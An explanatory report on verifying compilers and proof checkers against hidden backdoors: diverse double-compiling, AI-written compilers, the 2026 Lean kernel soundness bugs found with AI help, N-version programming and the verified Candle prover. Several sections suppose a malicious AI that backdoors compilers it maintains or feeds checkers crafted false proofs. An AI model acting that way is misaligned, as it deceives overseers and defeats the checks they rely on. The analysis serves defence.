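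Wheeler's defence is that the verifier chooses T. The verifier can keep the choice secret, make it after the attack, or write a new compiler for the purpose. The verifier can also repeat the test with several compilers, as Skrimstad did in a 2018 thesis after planting a self-reproducing backdoor in the Go compiler, which the test exposed. The attacker has to compromise every compiler the verifier might use, because one clean T is enough to expose A. This is a strong defence against human attackers, but an AI that helps to maintain most of the popular compilers might already have compromised all the obvious candidates.

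An old T is safer because a binary from before the AI existed can't contain a trigger that the AI put there, provided that the copy is genuine. The verifier can check this by comparing copies from separate archives. The AI's best remaining chance would be to write S so that some flaw already in the old compiler produces exactly the right hidden lines, which seems very hard, especially for several old compilers at once. It would be simpler to keep adding modern language features to S until no old compiler can translate it. This would look like ordinary progress, and GCC's move to C++ had that effect without any malice. To preserve the test, people could insist that S use only an old, simple part of its language.

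A tool that both builds share could also defeat the test, even if T has not been tampered with. If a tampered strip program processes A, X and Y, it can add the same code to all of them, and the files will match. Wheeler suggests treating such tools as part of the compiler under test, or running the second build on a different operating system and processor.

The prover could also exploit existing compiler bugs without tampering with the compilers. In 2015 Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr wrote innocent-looking changes to sudo, a program that grants administrator rights. The changes created a backdoor only because a particular compiler mistranslated them. Diverse double-compiling would not flag that compiler, since its binary may match its source, which contains the same bug. A prover that contributed code to a proof checker could try the same attack.

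### Intermediate steps written by an AI

After an earlier attempt stalled in 2024, Zakaria used a large language model to write the rest of the build from the seed to Clang. The audit confirms that the build made nearly every program it ran, but does not evaluate the source code or the patches. A malicious patch to TinyCC could insert Thompson's code, and the later compilers would carry the backdoor even though their own source was clean. This is Wheeler's pop-up attack spread along a chain of programs. Few people would think to look for it in a patch to an old compiler used only to build the next one.

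The steps in Zakaria's case were mechanical and imitated those of existing distributions, so a reviewer can check them by comparing them with the versions that people wrote and reading only the differences. If an AI invented a new route, the reviewer would have no human-written version to compare it with.

Comparing compilers built by different routes can also expose a backdoor. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau published a C toolchain that starts from the standard Unix command language instead of hexadecimal digits. If two such chains share no intermediate programs and then build the same version of GCC with itself, the final files should be identical. A backdoor in one chain's patches would make them differ. This check offers no protection if the same AI wrote the patches for both chains, because it could have put the same backdoor in each.

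### AI-written second compilers

Writing a second compiler used to take years of expert work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote one in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler, from February 2026, is 100,000 lines of Rust and can compile a working Linux kernel. The programs it compiles run slowly, but that doesn't matter for this test. Jones's *An LLM generated C compiler* found that it handles correct C well but is very poor at detecting errors of meaning. That is a small drawback here, since S should already be correct. At this price, a verifier could commission a private compiler for a single test, which comes close to the secret second compiler that Wheeler imagined.

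Carlini's compiler was not developed entirely independently of GCC. The copies of Claude that wrote it had no internet access, but they found their mistakes by compiling some of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with their own compiler. This probably wouldn't pass on a backdoor, because the method checked whether the kernel worked and did not copy GCC's code. However, the demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, and a tampered version of either could alter the output directly, so a verifier would have to replace both. The compiler also handles only C, so it could test tcc or an old GCC but not a current one, which is written in C++.

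It is also hard to know what is in 100,000 lines of code that no person wrote. Jones found code that was supposed to perform an optimisation but did nothing in a few basic tests. That looks like an ordinary mistake, but a reader who overlooked it could also overlook a backdoor's trigger.

Several AI-written compilers may all come from the same model. *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI* describes another compiler, for the language Darklang, in which Claude wrote every line. Even without malice, compilers from one model may share its tendencies and mistakes, much as programs written separately by people do. If the model is malicious, copies working separately might still insert the same hidden lines, because they have the same training. Using a model from a different company would be better, though it may have learned from much of the same code.

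An AI-written compiler is still worth adding to a set of second compilers. It can expose tampering in A if it has not been tampered with itself, and the other compilers can still do so if it has. But it is a poor replacement for an old compiler that people wrote, because the old one's independence depends on a date that the verifier can check.

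## The errors AI found in the Lean proof checker in 2026

Even with a clean compiler, any mistakes in a checker's source code end up in the compiled program. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers published fixes for eight errors that let a prover get a false statement accepted, and AI systems helped find or exploit all eight. One error let a bogus disproof of a famous conjecture pass two checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

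### From January to July

In January, Hanson (2026) posted a short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. The proof put a negative number where Lean expects a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the kernel's fast arithmetic then gave contradictory answers when it compared that number with another. The proof passed SafeVerify, a tool for checking untrusted proofs, but not Lean's own tool, Comparator. SafeVerify loaded the compiled proof straight into memory, including the malformed number. Comparator writes the proof out as text and reads it back. The text format can't express the malformed number, so an ordinary number came back and the proof no longer worked.

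Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, explained in the same discussion why this caution is needed. In everyday use, Lean assumes an honest user and skips many checks to save time. For example, the kernel assumes that the data in memory are well formed, and a hostile program running alongside it can break that assumption. Böving wanted a judge that nobody could trick without finding a real bug in the kernel. Some errors in Lean are therefore dangerous only if hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel, while others remain dangerous even when the proof is passed through Comparator's text file.

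In March, Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search several checkers for proofs of falsehood. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel. The Lean result showed only that one model had failed to find such a proof, and newer models did better within four months.

On 22 July, Lean fixed an error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (Lean, 2026). The kernel creates temporary variables while it checks an expression. A finished declaration must not contain them, because they no longer refer to anything. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. Hostile code could exploit the gap only by running in the kernel's own process, so people who used Comparator were safe. Code running there could already cheat in simpler ways.

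### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture.

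The file had no marked gaps, and Lean reported that the proof used no axioms, so it passed the check that exposes cheats based on native_decide. The official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar meant the disproof as a cheeky part of a company launch.

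Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described the error a few days later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). It concerned inductive types, which define a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. Some definitions are nested. A tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, so "tree" appears inside "list of trees" while Lean is still defining it. The kernel handles this by generating and checking an auxiliary type, a version of "list" that holds only trees.

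A general type such as "list of X" has a parameter, X. A type can also have a phantom parameter, which its contents never mention, such as Y in "list of X with tag Y". When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped Y because nothing used it. The kernel then checked the auxiliary type and never examined what the author had written for Y. Kumar's file had a meaningless expression there, which the proof later used to derive a contradiction.

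nanoda did examine that position, but the old copy had an unrelated error. The expression was a projection, which takes one component out of a structured value, such as the first coordinate of a point. A projection names the type of structure it expects. The old nanoda did not check that this name matched the type of the value, so it accepted a projection meant for one type and applied to another.

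| Checker | Examined the phantom argument? | Checked the projection's type name? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before the fix | No | Never reached it | Accepted |
| nanoda, a week old | Yes | No | Accepted |
| nanoda, current | Yes | Yes | Rejected |

The postmortem shows that the two checkers had different blind spots and that the proof was built to exploit both. This contradicts *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), which attributes nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots".

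The disproof passed the second checker, nanoda, because the copy used was out of date. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda error, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. An attacker can also learn from a published fix what older copies get wrong. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that several people found such bugs at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had recently become available. Lean's developers told anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. They now update nanoda daily in their online version of Comparator, which runs it by default.

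A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel. It is written in a different language, Lean itself, but its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel, so it lacked the same check. Carneiro and others are proving lean4lean correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that trying to complete that part would have exposed the bug.

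Lean's front end, which converts what a user types into declarations for the kernel, would have caught the bad expression. The file bypassed the front end by using metaprogramming, in which a program running inside Lean passes declarations directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided because an attacker can also write a compiled file by hand or change the contents of memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad declaration wherever it comes from.

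*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* notes that anyone who read Kumar's proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. But that proof was short enough to read, and a trick would be much harder to find in a proof that runs to millions of lines. The paper's authors have bet on whether a false proof will soon survive two days of expert scrutiny.

Security specialists treated the bug as a software vulnerability. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used it to prove that 0 = 1 and urged organisations that rely on Lean for security-critical work to recheck their proofs. The advisory also quotes de Moura as saying, "This is going to keep happening." On 20 August, VulnCheck listed the bug in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws (*Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, 2026).

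### OpenAI's two searches

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The developers made six fixes. They classed three of the problems as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness bug and two as less serious.

Only one of the three soundness bugs could get past Comparator when it ran the official kernel alone. That bug concerned the levels into which Lean sorts types. The lowest level is for propositions and has special rules, and the kernel sometimes failed to recognise it when it was expressed in a roundabout way. Another bug let an attacker give a declaration a name that clashed with those the kernel uses for its auxiliary types. The third was in the system that divides Lean code into modules.

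In August, Selsam used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. De Moura published a separate postmortem on this search on 24 August, and the Lean project described the fixes in September.

One error involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had confirmed as equal, which could put A and C in the same group. Whether it accepted A and C as equal then depended on which comparisons it had already made. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes an input that made the kernel get different results at two points while generating the induction rule for a new type. As a result, the rule's stated type no longer matched what the rule did, which allowed a proof of False. An OpenAI agent built two exploits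 from this error, and nanoda rejected both.

nanoda accepted the exploit for the next error. In Lean, any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal, so a later step must not be able to extract data from a proof. Otherwise someone could make one proof that contains "yes" and another that contains "no", extract both answers, and conclude that yes equals no. The kernel therefore tests whether a value is a proof before it allows an extraction. For some complicated expressions the test could not reach an answer. The kernel should have rejected them, but it treated the lack of an answer as "not a proof" and allowed the extraction. nanoda also let the false proof through, though the developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.

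The remaining error was in Lean's runtime, so it did not affect checkers built without that runtime.

| Error | Date of release notes | nanoda's result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary variable left in an opaque declaration | 22 July | Not reported |
| Unexamined phantom argument (Collatz) | 28 July | Rejected by the current version, accepted by a week-old one |
| Three soundness bugs from OpenAI's first search | 10 August | Rejected |
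| Equality test that depended on earlier comparisons | 14 September | Rejected |
| Failed test for whether a value is a proof | 14 September | Accepted |
| Error in the runtime | 14 September | Not affected |

All eight errors required a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to someone who receives proofs from a party they don't trust.

### Had an independent checker ever caught anything?

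Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case on 30 July in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing bulky proof objects for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding, when the breakdown comes, that the spare doesn't work either.

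He also argued that keeping proof objects had caused the errors in Lean, because systems that keep them tend to build complicated features, such as nested inductive types, into the kernel. Isabelle and HOL Light start from a few simple axioms and build recursive data types and functions from them outside the kernel. This takes much more work, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem because the kernel still checks every step.

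De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, doesn't mention Paulson, but it offers an answer to the objection by reporting that nanoda had caught every error in OpenAI's first batch. At least three of those errors allowed false proofs past the official kernel, so anyone who also ran nanoda would have been protected. This is good evidence that a second checker can stop an attack. It is weaker evidence that a second checker helps people discover errors, because Selsam's AI found these by searching the official kernel. Within weeks, however, nanoda accepted one of the false proofs from the August hunt.

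Proof objects also let Comparator check a proof separately from any hostile code that came with it, which the spare-car comparison leaves out. According to the release notes, this separation alone protected Comparator's users from three of the eight errors, without a second checker. In the HOL Light design, the prover's code normally runs in the same process as the kernel, which let Adams rename "true" as "false".

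Paulson's point about large kernels has held up better. The Collatz bug and the name clash were in the kernel's code for inductive types, and the exploit for the faulty equality test worked by making that code generate a bad induction rule. A smaller kernel would have had fewer places for such mistakes, though Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

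Long before proof checkers faced this problem, engineers had discussed how much protection a second program gives. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, hoping that each will make different mistakes, and a computer compares the results. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 and published the full account in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

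Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

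The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, the specification required a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the student with the most professional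 experience on similar systems made several of them.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one small program and concluded that extra versions might give less protection than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later thought that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce shared failures.

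Two of Lean's checkers, the official kernel and nanoda, mishandled the test for whether a value is a proof, and one of the bugs from OpenAI's first search also concerned recognising propositions. Some parts of a type checker are probably hard to get right, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

### What shared mistakes do to the odds

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 1,000 false proofs from some large collection. If their failures are independent, they will both accept a false proof in

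1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of cases. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a shared cause, such as a piece of copied code, which always makes both fail together. This cause alone produces a joint failure in

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

of cases. Independent failures add less than one in a million, so the total is still about one in 10,000. The pair is ten times better than a single checker, but 100 times worse than it would be with independent failures. Adding a third checker with the same shared cause barely helps, because all three still fail together about once in 10,000 cases.

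Proof checkers have one advantage over the systems that Knight and Leveson had in mind. Those systems often take a majority vote, so two faulty programs can outvote a correct one. A verifier can require every checker to accept a proof, so one correct checker is enough to stop a false proof. But a poor checker can then block a valid proof by crashing or by not supporting some feature.

The number of checkers is growing quickly. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean would come with four additional kernels, including nanoda, lean4lean and one that an AI had written and proved consistent. A single command rechecks a proof with all of them.

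People do not necessarily use the tools they have. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs before readers can rely on it.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many checkers on the same tests. When two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one is wrong, and Lean presents such comparisons as a way to expose bugs neither would catch alone. The developers also turn each known bug into a test. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* covers the Collatz bug, and 15 of the 19 entries reject the bad file. The two that accept it are an old version of the official kernel and a program that reads the file without checking the proof. Of the remaining two, one crashes and one declines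 to give a verdict.

The 19 entries are not all independent of one another. Three are versions of the official kernel, and names such as "still-nanoda" and "sokonanoda" suggest that some others derive from nanoda. Shared tests may also make the checkers' remaining errors more alike. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might remove a program's unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many programmers make. If so, a checker that passes every test in the Arena could still share errors with the others.

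### A prover that chooses the case

All of these rates assume that the cases are chosen at random. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, more than one program failed on about one in 800 random cases. An adversary with copies of the programs could have run the million tests privately, found the two cases in which eight programs failed, and submitted one of those, which would have succeeded against those eight programs every time. The failure rate affects only how long the adversary takes to find such a case.

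A single file can trigger errors in two checkers even if the errors are independent. A random file would almost never trigger both the Lean bug and the nanoda bug, but Kumar's file triggered both because it was designed to. Multiplying the two small probabilities therefore gives a verifier very little information about a prover that looks for both errors and combines them.

Combining bugs in two checkers can still be difficult. A prover can't put a separate false proof for each checker in one file, because each checker reads the whole file and would reject the proof meant for the other. It needs a single proof that both accept. The Collatz bug made this unusually easy because the official kernel ignored whatever was in the phantom position, so the file could put any expression there that nanoda misjudged. Other pairs of bugs may be impossible to combine.

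A second checker therefore makes a prover do more work, and how much more depends on the prover. Nanoda's record is not very reassuring. An AI found two proofs of falsehood in it in March, Chen reported another error in July, and in August one false proof passed both nanoda and the official kernel without needing a second bug. Nobody seems to have measured how much computing time it takes to fool both, and that figure would probably fall as models improve.

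A verifier could make the search harder by keeping one checker secret, as Wheeler suggested doing with the second compiler. The prover could not then practise on that checker, and it would risk exposure each time it submitted a false proof. But it could still guess where the checker's errors might be, starting with the parts that programmers tend to get wrong, such as nested types and the test for whether a value is a proof.

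## Candle, a proof checker proved correct down to machine code

Nobody had proved that the code behind the eight Lean errors was correct. Candle, a proof assistant from 2022, has a machine-checked proof covering its kernel, the compiler that translated the kernel, and the machine instructions that the processor runs. One of its four authors is Ramana Kumar, whose Lean file later appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The project goes back to a 2011 conference, where Freek Wiedijk heard a talk about verifying the software underneath a simpler prover and asked whether the same could be done for HOL Light.

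Candle is a close copy of HOL Light. Both use higher-order logic, which allows general statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects. According to *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022), the final result is that every theorem Candle sends to a special output channel follows from the rules of higher-order logic, as long as its binary is loaded into memory correctly and started at the right place.

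### A model of the logic in set theory

The proof first shows that the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, which requires a definition of truth. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, defined it using sets, extending earlier work by Harrison. Each type in the logic stands for a non-empty set. The type of truth values stands for a set with two elements, and the type of functions from A to B stands for the set of all such functions. Each expression stands for an element of its type's set. A theorem is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its assumptions are, whatever its undefined symbols stand for.

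The soundness proof then covers the rules one at a time. One rule derives "s = u" from "s = t" and "t = u". If s and t stand for the same element, and t and u do too, then so do s and u, so this rule preserves truth. The other rules need similar arguments. No series of these steps can reach the statement "false", because "false" is not true in the model.

Harrison had left out the rules for adding new definitions, and Kumar and colleagues included them. These rules are needed because a bad definition can introduce a contradiction. For example, a user who could define n as "the number equal to n + 1" could prove anything.

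### From the rules to a running program

The researchers next had to show that the kernel applies only these rules. They first wrote the kernel as mathematical functions in HOL4, another proof assistant for higher-order logic. They proved that each function gives a correct output when its inputs are correct, so any theorem the kernel returns has a derivation. A tool then translated each function into CakeML, a programming language in the same family as OCaml, and produced a proof that the new code computes the same result.

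A correct kernel is not enough, because a user's code can interfere with it, as Adams's renaming trick did in HOL Light. The proof for Candle therefore covers whatever code the user types in. It calls a value in memory safe if every theorem inside it has a derivation and every formula inside it is well formed. The argument has three steps:

1. When Candle starts accepting input, every value that user code can reach is safe.
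2. Ordinary code can copy, store and combine these values, but it cannot build a theorem.
3. Kernel functions can build theorems, and safe inputs to them give safe outputs.

Unsafe values therefore never appear, however long the program runs. The second step depends on a check that Candle makes before it runs any user code, which rejects code that tries to construct a theorem directly or write to the special output channel. Adams's trick also fails because this line of work closed the gap that mutable strings left in the OCaml version, as *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains.

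The special channel deals with the display problem. HOL Light lets users install their own code for printing formulas, so nobody can prove in advance that the screen will show the right formula. Candle's kernel has a separate printer whose output is ugly but unambiguous, so a reader can always recover the exact theorem and the definitions behind it. For the theorem "true", which HOL Light prints as `T`, this printer outputs `(Sequent nil (Const T (Tyapp bool)))`, followed by the definition of T. It would show Adams's variable with "for every y" in its name as a variable.

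CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that the special channel prints to standard output by default, along with all other text. A hostile proof script could print a convincing imitation of a theorem there without violating the soundness proof, which covers only the channel. Anyone checking a stranger's proofs would need to redirect the channel, which means editing a file and rebuilding the program.

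A second checker from the same project doesn't run any code from whoever supplied the proof. Abrahamsson wrote it to read proofs stored in OpenTheory, a file format that several proof assistants for higher-order logic can use. It relies on Candle's kernel, and its correctness proof also extends to machine code. Reading a proof file instead of running supplied code is probably the better design for a verifier facing a stronger prover, for the same reason that Lean's Comparator passes proofs through a text file.

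### A kernel that can afford to grow

Before Candle, people trusted a HOL Light kernel mainly because they could read it. That made developers reluctant to add anything to it, including fast arithmetic. To prove that 5 + 9 + 1 = 15, a system without fast arithmetic rewrites the numbers bit by bit, applying a logical rule at each step.

Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function to Candle's kernel that does the sum with ordinary machine arithmetic and returns the equation as a theorem. They first had to prove that every such equation has a derivation, even though the kernel never writes it out. In their tests, the new function was several orders of magnitude faster than the methods in similar systems.

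Similar shortcuts in Lean caused January's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and one of the errors fixed in September. A proof requirement like Candle's would have forced the programmers to handle malformed numbers or rule them out. Such a requirement also weakens Paulson's argument for small kernels, but the argument still has some force because a larger kernel needs a larger proof, and someone has to keep the proof up to date with the kernel.

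### Running a compiler by logical deduction

The verified CakeML compiler extends the result from source code to machine code. It translates the program through a series of intermediate languages (twelve in the 2019 version), each a little closer to machine code. Its developers proved that every stage preserves the program's behaviour.

That proof is about a mathematical function called compile, which takes a program and returns a list of bytes. To get an actual binary, someone has to calculate the function's value. People usually turn the function into a program and run it, which requires another compiler. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes how to calculate the value by proof instead.

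A small example shows how this works. Suppose HOL4 has a definition of a function called sum that adds up a list:

```
sum [5, 9, 1] = 5 + sum [9, 1]
              = 5 + (9 + sum [1])
              = 5 + (9 + (1 + sum []))
              = 5 + (9 + (1 + 0))
              = 15
```

Each line follows from the one above by the definition of sum or a law of arithmetic, and HOL4's kernel checks every step. The result is the theorem "sum [5, 9, 1] = 15". In the same way, HOL4 can start from "compile(program)" and end with a theorem whose right-hand side is the binary, written as a long list of numbers.

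The developers used this method to compile the compiler itself. Let P be the compiler written as a CakeML program and B the resulting bytes:

```
P computes the function compile     (the translation tool proves this)
compile(P) = B                      (HOL4 proves this by calculation)
B behaves as P does                 (from the proof about compile)
So B computes the function compile
```

Tan and colleagues report that translating the compiler into P took about 9 hours and calculating B took between 24 and 30. Assigning the program's variables to the processor's few registers was too slow even by that standard, so the developers let an ordinary, unproved program do it. HOL4 then only had to confirm that the assignment was valid, so a fault in this program could waste time but not introduce an error.

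For Candle, HOL4 likewise calculates compile(Candle's source code) and proves which bytes result. The theorem about those bytes then doesn't have to refer to the compiler. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, sees this as the purpose of the method.

The theorem's one exception, which Myreen calls "irritating", is that the binary may stop early because it has run out of memory. Source programs can use lists and numbers of any size, but a real machine has finite memory. A compiler with a hidden instruction to stop on certain inputs would technically satisfy the theorem. In a proof checker, such an instruction could block a valid proof but could not make an invalid one pass.

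### Why Thompson's attack fails on the output

Thompson's backdoor passes from one compiler binary to the next, but no earlier CakeML binary is used to calculate B. If B contained an extra test for a secret key, the equation compile(P) = B would be false, and HOL4 could not prove it unless HOL4 itself was faulty.

The proof would also expose a backdoor written into the compiler's source, which diverse double-compiling cannot detect. If somebody added one to the function `compile`, the compiler would no longer preserve the behaviour of every program, and the proof that it does would fail.

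CompCert, a verified compiler for C, lacks this protection. Its developers wrote and proved most of it in Coq, but Coq then converts it into OCaml, which the OCaml compiler turns into a binary. A tampered OCaml compiler could add a backdoor to CompCert without affecting the proof. Camlboot's test of the OCaml binary reduces this risk, but only for the version tested.

### Where the problem returns

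HOL4 is also a program that has to be compiled, and CakeML's build instructions use Poly/ML 5.7.1, an unverified Standard ML compiler. Poly/ML is written largely in Standard ML, so it meets the conditions for Thompson's attack. A tampered copy could add a secret-key test to HOL4's kernel, which would then accept a false statement about Candle. It could also let HOL4 prove the correct list of bytes, then alter them as HOL4 wrote them to disk.

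Such an attack is harder than Thompson's, because the hidden code in Poly/ML must make HOL4 put a different backdoor into Candle. A more capable AI could probably manage this, but people can test for it. The value of compile(P) is a mathematical fact, so everybody who calculates it should get the same bytes. A verifier could repeat the calculation with a HOL4 built by another compiler, on another kind of machine, and compare the files. This check, which is much like diverse double-compiling, would catch altered bytes but not a false proof that compile is correct. To catch that, the verifier would have to recheck the whole development.

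Kumar proposed that theorem provers should be able to verify themselves, and saw Candle's kernel as a candidate. If Candle could replay the proof of its own correctness, Poly/ML would no longer be the only compiler behind the result. The replay would be weak evidence on its own, since a Candle binary with a backdoor could accept that proof regardless. Kumar acknowledged a risk of infinite regress and wrote that "a line must be drawn somewhere".

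Some unverified code also goes into the finished program. Installing Candle requires a C compiler, because a C file connects the verified bytes to the operating system. One function in this file receives each theorem from the special channel and prints it. A tampered C compiler could make that function print something else. Tan and colleagues also did not verify linking, the step that joins the pieces of a program into one file. The C file is a much smaller target than a whole compiler, and a person could check the machine instructions of its printing function by hand.

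The proof stops at a mathematical model of an x86-64 processor. The CakeML project has also proved a small processor design correct, but no such proof covers the processor in an ordinary computer running Candle.

To understand what the theorem means, a reader has to study this processor model, the rules of the logic and the description of the output channel. A reader who trusts HOL4 can skip the rest, which is long. Kumar counted roughly 100,000 lines of definitions and proofs in the CakeML repository at the time of the dissertation, excluding HOL4's own libraries.

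### Milawa and Metamath Zero

Before Candle, Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen had already proved another prover, Milawa, correct down to machine code. Milawa runs on a verified version of the language Lisp. Abrahamsson considers the Milawa and Candle proofs similar in reach. Milawa's logic is much simpler, with functions but no "for all" or "there exists", and Lisp is easier to verify than the language underneath HOL Light. Milawa can also replace its own checker in stages. Once a small checker has approved a proof that a slightly more powerful one is sound, the more powerful one replaces it, and the process repeats.

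Mario Carneiro, who also wrote lean4lean, took a different approach with Metamath Zero. Its checker is very simple, with no interactive features or automation, so a reader doesn't have to trust a complicated programming language. Carneiro described the proof rules and an x86-64 processor in Metamath Zero itself, as a first step towards having it verify its own binary. When Abrahamsson wrote in 2022, no proof yet connected the rules to the checker that people ran. The planned proof would show only that the checker follows its rules, because the project had no separate definition of truth to test those rules against.

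A verifier who has to examine a checker without outside help may benefit more from Metamath Zero's simplicity than from Candle's longer proof. Candle has the advantage that mathematicians can use it much as they use HOL Light, although in 2022 it ran most of HOL Light's startup files but not yet the whole standard library.

### What no system can prove about itself

A proof assistant such as HOL Light cannot prove its own logic sound without extra assumptions, unless that logic is inconsistent. This follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it can express ordinary arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. A proof of soundness would also be a proof of consistency, since a sound system never proves a false statement. An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, because it can prove everything.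 If HOL Light ever proved its own consistency without extra assumptions, that would be a reason to stop using it.

Harrison's work on HOL Light shows how people deal with the limit. Harrison proved two results, and each assumed more than the system it was about:

| Logic that Harrison proved consistent | Logic used for the proof |
|---|---|
| HOL Light's logic without the axiom of infinity | HOL Light's full logic |
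| HOL Light's full logic | The same logic with a new axiom that provides a larger universe of sets |

The axiom of infinity provides a type with infinitely many members, such as the whole numbers. Without it, every type in the model can be finite. For example, the truth values have 2 members, and there are 2² = 4 functions from truth values to truth values. There are 2⁴ = 16 functions from those four to truth values, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 at the next level, and so on. A single infinite set can hold all of these, and the full logic can construct one. Once the logic includes the whole numbers, the same process produces an endless series of ever larger infinite sets. A model needs a set big enough to hold them all, and the logic cannot prove that such a set exists, so Harrison added its existence as an axiom.

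*HOL in HOL* (2026) makes the same division, treating consistency with and without the axiom of infinity. A related formal proof by Christoph Benzmüller and Daniel Kirchner uses a universe of sets for the version with the axiom.

Gödel's limit affects only part of the argument for Candle. HOL4 can prove that the binary follows the rules of higher-order logic without any new axiom, because this is a claim about a program. Proving that the rules lead only to truths requires the model in set theory, and therefore the stronger assumption.

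This is one of the least worrying assumptions in the chain. To exploit it, a stronger prover would have to find a contradiction in principles that mathematicians have used for about a century. The Lean fixes suggest that finding a programming error is far easier.

### Errors at the edge of the proof

People have tested several pieces of verified software hard enough to find errors, but very few were in the parts that the proofs covered. The rest were in neighbouring code that nobody had proved correct, in mistaken descriptions of the machine, or in specifications that left something out.

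The best-known test used Csmith, a program that generates random C programs to check whether compilers translate them correctly. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the software underneath the Clang compiler, while in CompCert it found bugs only in the unverified parts. Engineers now use CompCert for safety systems in nuclear power plants. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes one such system, whose developers strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions.

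In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) reviewed the bugs found in CompCert and in versions derived from it. The proof ends with a list of instructions in the computer's memory, which unproved code then prints as text for an assembler. In one derived version, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite answer. Another bug, in the code for copying blocks of memory, made the compiler produce wrong programs on four kinds of processor without warning.

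The description of the processor can also be wrong. One chip has an instruction for reading memory that returns 0 when the address is invalid. A derived version of CompCert modeled this instruction using CompCert's definition of an invalid address, which is broader than the chip's. At some addresses, the model therefore gave 0 where the chip would return whatever was stored there, and the proofs still succeeded because they were about the model.

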